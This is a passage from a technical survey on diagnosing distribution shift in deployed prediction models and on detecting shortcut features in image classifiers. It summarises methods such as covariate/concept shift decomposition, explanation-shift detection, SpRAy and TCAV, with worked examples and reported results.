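A doctor could look up the tumours in this narrow band and see which model was right about them.

Across 13 datasets, the joint trees produced an average of 21 rules, compared with 337 for pairs of separate trees. The models disagreed on about the same share of the cases each method flagged, but the joint trees found roughly a quarter fewer of the disagreements.

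The method works much better when two models disagree often. For one pair of income models that disagreed on 20% of people, the rules found 88% of the disagreements, and 96% of the people they flagged were real disagreements. For a pair that disagreed on 11% of cases in another dataset, the rules found 2% of the disagreements, and 10% of the cases they flagged were real disagreements, which is no better than picking cases at random. A short or empty list of rules is therefore poor evidence that two models agree.

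Haldar and colleagues compared models trained on the same data, not models from two places. In their one practical case, they compared an advertising model before and after an adjustment for bias. The original model already predicted too many purchases by people who didn't own homes. The joint tree showed that the adjusted model predicted even more purchases by some non-homeowners outside the ages of 25 to 34, which an average over all customers could easily have hidden.

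Two hospitals could use the method in the same way, by running both models on one hospital's patients. They would first have to choose a threshold for turning risk scores into labels. If one model gives everyone a slightly higher risk, a shared threshold will produce disagreements even though the models rank patients identically.

### How much of a drop comes from each kind of shift

Curves and rules can show which features differ between two places, but not how much each difference affects accuracy. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides a drop in performance into a part due to covariate shift and a part due to concept shift.

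The difficulty is that some patients at the new hospital may be unlike any at the old one. Nobody can say whether the relation between their features and outcomes has changed, because there is nothing to compare it with. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the hospitals on a shared mix of patients, which gives the most weight to kinds of patient that are common at both:

s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

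Here p(x) and q(x) are the shares of patients of kind x at the old and new hospitals. Let L be a model's average error on a hospital's actual patients and S its average error on the shared mix, using that hospital's outcomes. Then

L(new) − L(old) = [S(old) − L(old)] + [S(new) − S(old)] + [L(new) − S(new)]

The middle term measures concept shift, because only the outcomes change. The first and last terms measure covariate shift, because only the mix of patients changes. The first covers patients who were already difficult for the model and become more common. The last covers patients who were rare or absent at the old hospital.

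Suppose a model has these error rates:

| Patients | Share, old hospital | Share, new hospital | Shared mix | Error, old hospital | Error, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 15% |
| 70 and over | 20% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 25% |
| Average | | | | 12% | 23% |

On the shared mix, the average error is 15% with the old hospital's outcomes and 20% with the new hospital's. The 11-point rise from 12% to 23% divides into 15 − 12 = 3, 20 − 15 = 5 and 23 − 20 = 3. Covariate shift accounts for the first and third parts, a total of 6 points, and concept shift accounts for the other 5.

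With 28 features, there are too many kinds of patient to list in a table, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to predict which hospital each patient came from. If the two samples are equally large, each patient's weight is the estimated probability that they came from the other hospital. Patients who could have come from either hospital then count most, as in the formula for the shared mix.

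They tested this on a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. It was right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where the researchers trained it, but only 61% in Maryland. The three terms were 0.8, 6.3 and 1.4 points, so the second, concept shift, accounted for most of the drop. The researchers had caused this shift deliberately by leaving out education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. When they added education and retrained the model in West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

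This example also shows that the kind of shift we see depends on which columns the data contain. If the data omit education, two people with identical records have different chances of a job in the two states. Adding an education column turns much of that difference into a change in the mix of people. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that concept shift is common in tabular data because important variables are so often missing. In medicine, *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) gives differences in standards of care and unrecorded genetic changes as examples.

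The size of each term is only a rough guide to the remedy. When Cai and colleagues trained the job model only on people aged 25 or under, the last term accounted for nearly all of a 17-point drop, and the obvious remedy was to collect data on older people. In another test, young people were overrepresented in the training data. The last term was again the largest, at 5.2 points compared with 2.0 for the first, but no new data were needed. Giving more weight to the older people already in the data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%.

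Reweighting is much less promising when the relation itself has changed. Ren and colleagues reweighted each psychiatric hospital's patients to resemble those of the hospital where they wanted to use the model, but this didn't improve the predictions. This fits the opposite effects they found for length of stay and anxiety. However, their features predicted readmission poorly at three of the four hospitals even before reweighting, so there was little predictive information for reweighting to use.

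Correcting for one kind of shift can create the other. Cai and colleagues examined a method that trains an image classifier to represent old and new satellite images so similarly that they are hard to tell apart. Compared with ordinary training, it cut the loss from covariate shift from 7.4 points to 1.7 but raised the loss from concept shift from about zero to 5.3, so the total barely changed. The loss from concept shift rose because images with different labels now had similar representations.

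An average over everyone can also hide where each shift lowers accuracy. SHIFT, Singh and colleagues' method for finding subgroups in which accuracy falls, makes a similar division within each subgroup and then looks for features that could explain it. In the readmission model described earlier, the number of emergency visits was the leading explanation for both covariate shift and concept shift. The researchers note that this combination can mean that a feature's definition has changed, as it had here. Inspired oxygen fits the same pattern, since its averages differ between Dresden and Boston and its curves are opposite.

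Singh and colleagues also used the diagnosis to repair a model they had moved from Nebraska to Louisiana, which predicts who has public health insurance. Its AUROC in Louisiana was 0.692. Retraining the model for everyone raised this to 0.730. Updating it only for the affected subgroup, using only the demographic features that SHIFT had flagged, raised it to 0.748. The confidence intervals for the two repairs overlap, so the targeted update may not be better overall. But full retraining made predictions worse for some people, which the targeted update largely avoided.

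These divisions work only for measures that average an error over individual cases. The AUROC compares pairs of patients, so the losses in the Dresden and Boston study can be divided this way only by switching to another measure, such as the error rate. Both hospitals must also have recorded outcomes, and their patients must overlap in their characteristics. At the hospital that orders a blood culture for everyone, patients with normal vital signs and a culture are unlike any in the original data. If a model that relies on cultures fails for them, the whole drop is assigned to the last term and counts as covariate shift, even though the change is in what a culture order means.

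## Detecting changed model behaviour without labels

Dividing a drop in performance between covariate shift and concept shift requires outcomes from both hospitals. A hospital that has just started using a model has only the inputs and the predictions, but it can still check whether the model uses the inputs in the same way as it did for the original patients.

The simplest checks compare the new inputs or the new predictions with the old ones. But a test on inputs raises an alarm even if the only feature that changed is one the model ignores, and a test on predictions misses changes that cancel out. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, compare SHAP values instead, meaning each feature's share of each prediction. They call a difference between the old and new SHAP values an explanation shift. Their detector works as follows:

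1. Set aside some of the original patients and train the model on the rest.
2. Compute SHAP values for the patients set aside and for the new patients.
3. Label the two groups 0 and 1, and train a second classifier on half of these patients to predict the label from the SHAP values.
4. Measure the second classifier's AUROC on the other half. If it is close to 0.5, the classifier can't tell the groups apart. A higher value indicates an explanation shift.
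5. If the second classifier is a logistic regression, read its weights to see which features' contributions have changed.

Even when nothing has changed, the AUROC will differ somewhat from 0.5 by chance. With n test patients from each group, its standard deviation is then √((2n + 1) / 12n²). For 1,000 patients from each group that is 0.013, so the AUROC would exceed 0.52 about 5% of the time. The same 5% threshold is 0.57 for 100 patients from each group and 0.503 for 50,000. A large hospital would therefore get alarms about differences too small to matter unless it also decided how big a shift is worth investigating.

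### A shift that the predictions hide

Suppose a risk score is f = x₁ + x₂, where the two measurements are independent and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The SHAP values of this model are

φ₁ = x₁ − μ₁ and φ₂ = x₂ − μ₂

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages for the original patients. At a new hospital, the average of x₁ is higher by 1 and the average of x₂ is lower by 1:

| | Original patients | New patients |
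|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | μ₁ + μ₂ | μ₁ + μ₂ |
| Standard deviation of predictions | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Average SHAP value of x₁ | 0 | +1 |
| Average SHAP value of x₂ | 0 | −1 |

The predictions have exactly the same distribution at both hospitals, so no test on them can detect the change. With equal numbers of old and new patients, the best classifier for the SHAP values is

log odds that a patient is new = φ₁ − φ₂ − 1

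Its AUROC is 0.84, and its weights of +1 and −1 show that the two contributions moved in opposite directions. This works only if μ₁ and μ₂ still come from the original patients. If an analyst recalculated them at the new hospital, both SHAP values would average zero again and the shift in their averages would disappear.

A test on the inputs would also have detected this change, because this model's SHAP values are the inputs minus a constant. The two tests can give different results if the data include a third measurement, x₃, that the model doesn't use. Its SHAP value is always zero, so a change in x₃ sets off the input test but not the explanation test. Mougan and colleagues confirmed this with boosted trees and 50,000 simulated cases.

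Ignoring x₃ can be a mistake. If x₃ records the type of ward, a change in it may mean that patients are receiving different treatment, which could change their outcomes. It makes sense to keep the input test as well, but treat its alarms as less urgent.

The explanation test can also raise a false alarm. If a patient's true risk is x₁ + x₂ at both hospitals, the model is as accurate at the new hospital as at the original one.

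### Tests on simulated and census data

In one simulation, Mougan and colleagues trained boosted trees on the outcome x₁ · x₂ + x₃ with independent features, then generated new data in which x₁ and x₂ were increasingly correlated. In another experiment, they trained income models on census data from white Americans and applied them to data with a growing share of Black Americans. The table shows how closely each measure of shift followed the true size of the shift, where 1 means that it rose in a straight line:

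| What is compared | Changing correlation | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values, by classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Inputs, one at a time | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Inputs, by classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Predictions, by classifier | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Predictions, by distance between distributions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Order of features by SHAP importance | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

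The SHAP values did well in the simulation because the model multiplies x₁ by x₂. When both inputs average zero, the product gives each a SHAP value of x₁x₂/2, which averages to half the correlation. A change in the correlation therefore shifts the average SHAP value even if each input's own distribution stays the same, and this shift is easy to detect.

The 0.18 probably understates how well a classifier on inputs can do. The classifier on SHAP values was a logistic regression, and if the one on inputs was too, it could not detect a changed correlation. A tree-based classifier could have.

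Measuring the distance between the old and new predictions worked almost as well as the SHAP values in all three columns, and it is much simpler. The main reason to use SHAP values is that they also show which features are responsible. (The scores in the table reward a measure for rising steadily, so they don't show how often either method would raise a false alarm.)

A further experiment used a model trained on Californian census data from 2014 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Of the places tested with 2018 data, California had the smallest explanation shift and Puerto Rico the largest. Place of birth contributed most to the shift in Puerto Rico, which is plausible because most people there were born in Puerto Rico and few Californians were. For a model that predicted long commutes, the largest shift was in Kansas, so the same change of population can affect two models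 quite differently. The paper doesn't compare these shifts with losses of accuracy, so the Puerto Rico result is not evidence that the income model failed there.

### Why comparing rankings is not enough

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, present apparently strong evidence against monitoring through SHAP values. When they added random noise to a simulated dataset, a random forest's AUROC fell from 0.947 to 0.846, but its top five features by SHAP importance stayed in the same order. They also disturbed age and race in the COMPAS data on reoffending. Among people who did not reoffend, the share wrongly flagged rose from 38% to 70% in the group the researchers treat as protected, and from 10% to 36% in the other. Age was not among the top five features before or after the change.

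This is evidence against comparing rankings, which discard most of the information in the SHAP values. In the example with x₁ + x₂, the importance of both features rises from 0.80 to 1.17, so comparing their ranks would not reveal the change.

The COMPAS failure should have been detectable without outcome data. Accuracy fell by only about 4 points in each group, so the model must have flagged far more people, including more of those who did reoffend. Because SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, a large change in the predictions must change the SHAP values. Either a classifier trained on the SHAP values or a simple count of the people flagged could have detected the change.

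Zafar and colleagues recommend also fitting a surrogate decision tree to the model's predictions before and after a possible shift. The order of the tree's top five features changed in all 22 of their tests, but these included one in which the AUROC only went from 0.8700 to 0.8699, and none of the tests left the data unchanged. A changed tree is weak evidence of a shift, because surrogate trees can change a lot even when the model and the population stay the same, as the ten trees extracted from one diabetes forest did.

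### Changes that leave no trace in the explanations

SHAP values don't depend on outcomes. If p(y|x) changes but p(x) doesn't, the distributions of the inputs, predictions and SHAP values all stay the same.

Suppose the patients who deteriorate are exactly those with a score above zero at the original hospital and exactly those with a score below zero at the new one. If both hospitals receive the same kinds of patient, the model's AUROC falls from 1 to 0, while the AUROC of the explanation shift detector stays at 0.5. In real data, albumin values looked alike in Boston and Dresden but had opposite relations with death, a change that this kind of monitoring could easily miss.

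Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect concept shift or predict a loss of accuracy. They suggest training a second model in the new setting if outcomes are available there, and comparing its SHAP values with the first model's, the approach used in the Dresden and Boston study.

### Estimating how much accuracy has been lost

A hospital can't tell from an alarm whether the model is still good enough to use. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that estimating an arbitrary classifier's accuracy from unlabelled data requires assumptions about the shift that are strong enough to determine p(y|x) in the new setting.

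For example, suppose a model predicts an infection whenever a patient has a cough. At the original hospital half of the patients are infected, and 90% of infected patients and 30% of the others cough, so 60% of all patients cough and the model is right 80% of the time. At a new hospital 78% of patients cough. There are at least two possible explanations:

- A cough may mean the same as before, so that 75% of coughing patients and 12.5% of the rest are infected. The model's accuracy is then 0.78 · 75% + 0.22 · 87.5%, or about 78%.
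- The infection may be more common but cause coughs as often as before. In that case 80% of patients are infected, and the accuracy is 0.8 · 90% + 0.2 · 70%, or 86%.

The unlabelled data are identical in the two cases, but accuracy falls in one and rises in the other.

Methods for estimating accuracy therefore differ mainly in what they assume. Garg and colleagues assume that the model's confidence remains informative. If the model is wrong for 20% of the original held-out cases, they find the confidence threshold that 20% of those cases fall below. If 35% of new cases fall below the same threshold, the estimated error is 35%. Their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods on their image and text datasets, although they note that the method must fail for some shifts.

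Another common method, importance weighting, gives more weight to the original labelled cases that resemble the new ones and recalculates the model's performance. The method assumes covariate shift. In *Entropic Projection Alignment*, Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) choose the weights so that the distribution of each feature and of the model's predictions matches the new data, while changing the weights as little as possible. They report error estimates 30–70% better than rival methods, but warn that no reweighting will work if the two settings are incompatible.

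Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show how much the wrong assumption can cost. They estimated the F1 score of a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. One method was importance weighting. The other, optimal transport, matches new cases to old ones and reuses the old labels, which assumes that the recorded inputs have changed but the outcomes have not. The table gives the average error of each estimate:

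| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The system lost listening data for half of the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When the system lost data, it recorded many active customers as having listened to nothing. Importance weighting treated them as if they had stopped listening, and its estimate was worse than assuming nothing had changed. Hospitals have similar problems, such as the vancomycin code in the kidney injury study.

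Leest and colleagues get better estimates by copying the fault onto the original labelled data, for instance by deleting the same column for the same share of cases, and then reweighting that data using the features the fault didn't affect. Across 12 datasets with artificially missing values, their estimates of the F1 score were off by 2.6 points on average, compared with 4.0 for importance weighting and 4.8 for assuming no change. The method needs system logs that identify the faulty data. In a 12-week demonstration, it missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of customers leaving almost doubled. The researchers don't know the cause, but a change in how customers with the same recorded habits behave would have this effect.

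Some researchers try only to limit alarms to harmful shifts, without estimating accuracy. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) generate many variants of a neural network that are all plausible given the training data. They find the variant that disagrees most with the main model on a batch of new cases, and raise an alarm if the disagreement is unusually high compared with that on batches of held-out cases. They expect the variants to disagree most about cases for which the training data don't determine the answer.

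A model trained on hospital records of patients from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days lost little accuracy in later years, and the method raised few alarms. Accuracy fell when the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to older ones. The method detected this problem, as did the methods they compared it with.

Results on small batches were less consistent. With 50 heart patients from other hospitals, the method of Nguyen and colleagues detected the deterioration 69% of the time, compared with 98% for a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones. With 50 photographs from a newly collected set, the detection rates were 74% for the method and 4% for the classifier. Because the method uses only inputs, it can't detect a pure concept shift either.

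A small random sample of outcomes can reveal a large concept shift, since even 25 patients are usually enough to tell a 40% error rate from a 10% one.

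## Finding shortcuts in image classifiers

Feature rankings and effect curves are of little use for single pixels, because the same pixel may show part of a horse in one photograph and sky in the next. Averaging over many images doesn't help either. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that recognises some ships by their sails and others by the bow or wheelhouse, but the average over all ships highlights only the centre of the image.

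Another proposed method for producing a global explanation starts with a local explanation of every image, a heatmap that highlights the pixels that contributed most to the prediction, and then groups similar heatmaps. Ideally, each group corresponds to one way the model recognises the class. If all the heatmaps in a group highlight a watermark, the model is probably using a shortcut. Researchers often call such a model a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a Berlin horse that people believed could do arithmetic until a 1907 investigation found that it was reading its questioner's body language.

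### From heatmaps to groups

Lapuschkin and colleagues make their heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's output among the pixels. It works backwards through the network. Each neuron passes its share of the output, R, to the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions z:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Suppose a neuron has a share of 9 and receives contributions of 4 and 2 from two neurons below it. It divides its share in proportion to those contributions, passing 6 to the first neuron and 3 to the second. Each neuron passes on its whole share, so the pixel scores add up to the model's output.

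The method for grouping the heatmaps, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), has five steps:

1. Make a heatmap for every image of one class, such as all the horses.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Link each heatmap to the few that resemble it most. The strength of a link between heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ can be sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical heatmaps and close to 0 for very different ones. All other links are 0.
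4. Put the link strengths in a matrix S and compute the eigenvalues of L = I − D⁻¹S, where D is a diagonal matrix of each heatmap's total link strength.
5. Sort the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and look for a sudden jump, the eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of groups.

The last step works because every group with only weak links to the rest produces an eigenvalue near zero. For example, suppose three heatmaps highlight a horse and three highlight a tag in the corner. If the links have strength 1 within each group and 0.05 between the groups, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.14 and then 1.47 four times. The jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups. If all six heatmaps were equally similar to each other, the eigenvalues would be 0 and then 1.2 five times, indicating one group.

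A person then looks at each group and decides whether it reflects a sensible way to recognise the class. The analysis groups heatmaps instead of photographs because photographs of horses would group by visual similarity, whether or not the model uses the features they share.

### A photographer's tag and a blue border

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was an older type of model based on Fisher vectors, which summarise small patches of an image. Both recognised horses very accurately in the test photographs.

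The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. The older model's heatmaps often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. When the researchers cut the tag out, the older model's score for "horse" fell considerably, while the network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". The test photographs had the same tags, and nobody noticed the problem for almost a decade.

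SpRAy sorted the older model's horse heatmaps into four groups: a horse and rider, a tag on an upright photograph, a tag on a wide photograph, and hurdles or other riding equipment. But the researchers had already found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps.

The aeroplane class is better evidence for the method, because SpRAy led the researchers to a shortcut they had missed when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand. The neural network needed square images, so they had padded the photographs at the edges. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers found this after SpRAy's eigenvalues for aeroplanes showed a large gap. Changing how they padded the images strongly affected the network's output.

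### Ranking a thousand classes

Reading the eigenvalues of 20 classes is manageable, but ImageNet, a much larger collection, has 1,000. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, therefore extended SpRAy with a score that ranks the classes by how suspicious they look:

τ = average of R(C) over several ways C of dividing a class's heatmaps into groups

R(C) is high when the groups are far apart compared with the spread inside them. A high τ suggests that the model recognises the class in clearly different ways, one of which may be a shortcut.

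They first tested the score on handwritten digits. For each digit from 0 to 9, they coloured 20% of that digit's training images and trained a new network. They then coloured every validation image, so that a network relying on colour would misclassify other digits as the one coloured in training. Accuracy fell from at least 98% to below 30% for the networks trained with coloured 0s, 3s, 6s, 7s and 9s, and all five had high scores. The network trained with coloured 8s also misclassified many coloured digits as 8s, but its score was close to zero, so the method missed it. The network trained with coloured 1s had a high score, although colour caused it to misclassify comparatively few digits.

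For ImageNet, Anders and colleagues examined the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. They found watermarks on garbage trucks and cartons, a grey border around mountain bikes, and shop mannequins in photographs of stoles. The score predicted such artefacts well among the top 20 classes but almost not at all among the rest. Even some of the lowest-scoring classes had artefacts, so they conclude that a low score doesn't show that a class is free of them. They decided by eye what counted as an artefact, so the results depend partly on their judgement.

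A high score doesn't prove there is a shortcut either. In the class "swimming trunks", the two most distinct groups were good examples of swimming trunks. The third consisted of men's bare chests, which often appear with swimming trunks. Someone who checked only the first group would have found nothing wrong.

A simpler method is to look for images that produce unusual activity inside the network, but it seems to work only when the altered images are also mislabelled. Anders and colleagues added a small grey patch to a quarter of the aeroplanes in another dataset, and this search found the patched images hardly better than chance, because the network processes a patched aeroplane much like any other. When they instead patched images of other things and labelled them "aeroplane", as an attacker might, the same search found them perfectly.

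### Testing for a named concept

Another way to summarise an image model is to measure how much it relies on a concept that a person can name, such as stripes or a hospital tag. The best-known method is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. The user collects some images that show the concept and some that don't, and records the activity a that each produces in one layer of the network. A linear classifier learns to tell the two sets apart, and its weights give a direction v that represents the concept. The model's sensitivity to the concept for one image is

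sensitivity = ∇f(a) · v

where f is the score for a class. A positive value means that slightly more of the concept would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this is true. If more "hospital tag" would raise the score for 90 of 100 images, the TCAV score is 0.9.

This gives a global explanation in words a doctor can understand, and it isn't tied to particular pixels. But such methods can measure only concepts the user has already thought of, as Anders and colleagues point out, and nobody would have thought to test the aeroplane classifier for blue padding.

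### When the reader doesn't know the shortcut

The strongest evidence against using explanations to find shortcuts comes from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They point out that in most earlier successes the researchers knew what they were looking for. To test the harder case of an unknown shortcut, they built models with shortcuts they knew about and checked whether explanations would alert someone who didn't.

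The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In each dataset, they added one of three artefacts to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the artefact to images it had assigned to other classes. They counted it as a shortcut model if more than 85% of its answers switched to the artefact's class. To count as clean, a model had to switch less than 10% of the time for every artefact.

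They tested three kinds of explanation: heatmaps from four methods, TCAV scores, and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction. All three could reveal the shortcut when the reader knew about the tag or stripes and examined images that contained them.

Background blur was much harder to detect. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed it, and TCAV had difficulty detecting it even when the researchers tested specifically for blur. Blur has no outline of its own, so when a heatmap highlights the background, a reader may well conclude that the model is using the scenery. The lists of influential images included more blurred ones for the shortcut model, but only if the reader knew to start from a blurred image.

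When the reader didn't know the artefact and looked only at ordinary images, TCAV scores for ordinary medical concepts were statistically indistinguishable between shortcut and clean models. Adebayo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for heatmaps with the tag and stripes, but their tag results are harder to interpret. They measured the similarity of two heatmaps on a scale where 1 means identical and 0.2 to 0.4 means weakly similar. For three of the four methods, heatmaps from shortcut and clean models had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 on ordinary images. However, any two separately trained networks might differ this much, and a reader would have no reason to suspect a tag that wasn't in the image.

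The heatmaps also raised false alarms. The table shows how closely heatmaps of tagged images matched an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag, with the range across the four methods:

| Images | Shortcut model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

For dogs, the simplest method gave the shortcut model a score of 0.71 and the clean model 0.76, so a reader would have been slightly more likely to suspect the clean model, which ignored the tag. TCAV did not have this problem.

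Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some participants were told that the model might rely on an artefact. These are the median answers, where 1 is "definitely not" and 5 is "definitely":

| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
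|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the shortcut model. Without a warning, heatmaps and TCAV scores lowered its median rating from 4 to 3 and left the clean model's at 4. This suggests the explanations raised some doubt, but a rating of 3 wouldn't stop a hospital from using the model.

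These tests don't show whether SpRAy would have found the shortcuts, because the participants didn't see grouped heatmaps. SpRAy examines every training image of a class, including any with the artefact, so its user doesn't have to guess which images to inspect. But a hospital that has bought a model may not have the training images. Grouping also can't correct misleading heatmaps. If they highlight tags that a clean model ignores, the tagged images may still form a suspicious group.

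### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations often do contain evidence of an unknown shortcut, even if people can't see it. They replace the human reader with a second classifier, which looks at an explanation and predicts whether it came from a shortcut model or a clean one. The procedure is as follows:

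1. Train 100 models with a shortcut and 100 without.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train the second classifier to tell them apart.
3. Test it on explanations of new images from the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score.

For any kind of explanation, a divergence score of 50% is no better than guessing. The similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used have no such baseline. In a simple test by Cardozo and colleagues with artificial heatmaps, pure noise scored 0.996 on one of these measures and ideal heatmaps scored 0.991. The divergence scores were 51% for noise and 82% for ideal heatmaps.

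They then tested real explanations of models that classify simple shapes, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the artefact. The table gives the range of scores across the three artefacts. "Unrelated images" had no artefact and came from classes that the shortcut didn't involve:

| Explanation | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, unrelated images | 3D shapes, all images | 3D shapes, unrelated images |
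|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 72–83% | 59–69% | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 71–86% | 68–87% | 62–84% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 58–65% | 57–72% | 56–64% |

The second classifier identified the shortcut models almost perfectly from heatmaps of unrelated 3D shapes, even though a person would see no sign of a shortcut in them. This is strong evidence that learning a shortcut changes a network's behaviour even on images unrelated to the shortcut.

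But it doesn't give an auditor a way to find unknown shortcuts. The second classifier learned from 140 models whose labels indicated whether they had the shortcut, and anyone who could build such a collection would already know what the artefact was. Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each artefact, so we also can't tell from the results whether one trained on stripes would notice a square. The two papers are compatible because explanations can contain evidence of a shortcut that a reader who doesn't already know about the shortcut has no practical way to use.

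### Finding and removing shortcuts with few examples

The most demanding recent test of SpRAy comes from Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They compared five ways of removing a shortcut from an image classifier when very few training images contradict it. They used five datasets:

| Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|
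| Is a small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| Is a person smiling? | How solid a watermark is |
| Is a person blond? | Gender |
| Does tissue contain cancer? | Colour cast that differs between two hospitals |
| Is an ovarian follicle growing? | Size of the follicle |

The follicle shortcut occurs naturally. For each of the other tasks, the researchers selected 1,000 images in two ways, which makes nine datasets. In the harder version, 98% of the images in one class have one value of the shortcut, and 98% of those in the other class have the opposite value. Only eight training images and two validation images in each class are exceptions.

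Ordinary validation was badly misleading. On the harder cancer dataset, the uncorrected model classified about 99% of the validation images correctly, but only about 55% of the images in a test set where cancer was equally common at both hospitals.

The researchers tried to repair each model in five ways:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of images from each combination of class and shortcut.
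- Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives the most weight to the combinations with the largest errors.
- P-ClArC finds the direction that represents the shortcut, as TCAV does for a concept, and gives every image the same value along it.
- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for reacting to that direction.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) makes small, realistic changes to each image until the model changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, for example because only the watermark is different, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.

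All except CFKD need labels that indicate which images have the shortcut. The researchers tested these methods with the true labels and again with labels from SpRAy, which were good enough to use on only five of the nine datasets. These are the averages of the paper's test accuracies, with each combination of class and shortcut counting equally:

| Method | Nine datasets, true labels | Five datasets, true labels | Same five, SpRAy labels |
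|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD (needs no labels) | 84.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

The three methods that use explanations did best on average, but the comparison put the other two, DFR and Group DRO, at a disadvantage. DFR's inventors recommend retraining on images the model hasn't seen. Here DFR usually had only 32 images, all from the training data, and the model already classified nearly all of them correctly, so it could learn little from them. Group DRO is normally used to train a model from the start, but here it was used to repair one that was already trained.

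CFKD also had the advantage of a teacher model that the researchers had trained on data without the shortcut. In practice the teacher would be an expert, who would have to judge four altered images for every original, or about 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000. Bender also led the development of CFKD, so a test by an unconnected team would be useful. Even with these advantages, CFKD didn't improve average accuracy on the easier cancer dataset, and accuracy on the worst combination fell from 42% to 36%. The researchers couldn't tell why, because they lacked the expertise to judge whether the altered tissue images were realistic.

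SpRAy worked well only for the squares. It produced no usable labels for gender. In one of the smiling datasets, it labelled 30 unsmiling faces as having a solid watermark, but only 20% of them did. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so the researchers drew the groups by hand on a map of the heatmaps after trying many settings. They knew which shortcut they were looking for, and doubt that someone who didn't know could have got the same results.

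Some of these failures might have been useful to someone auditing an unfamiliar model, who would want to know about any shortcut. In the cancer images, SpRAy picked out a black bar that covered part of some images and appeared in only one class. In the blond dataset, it often grouped faces by background colour. The researchers had planted neither pattern, and both may be shortcuts. Finding them counted against SpRAy because the study measured how well it recovered one particular shortcut.

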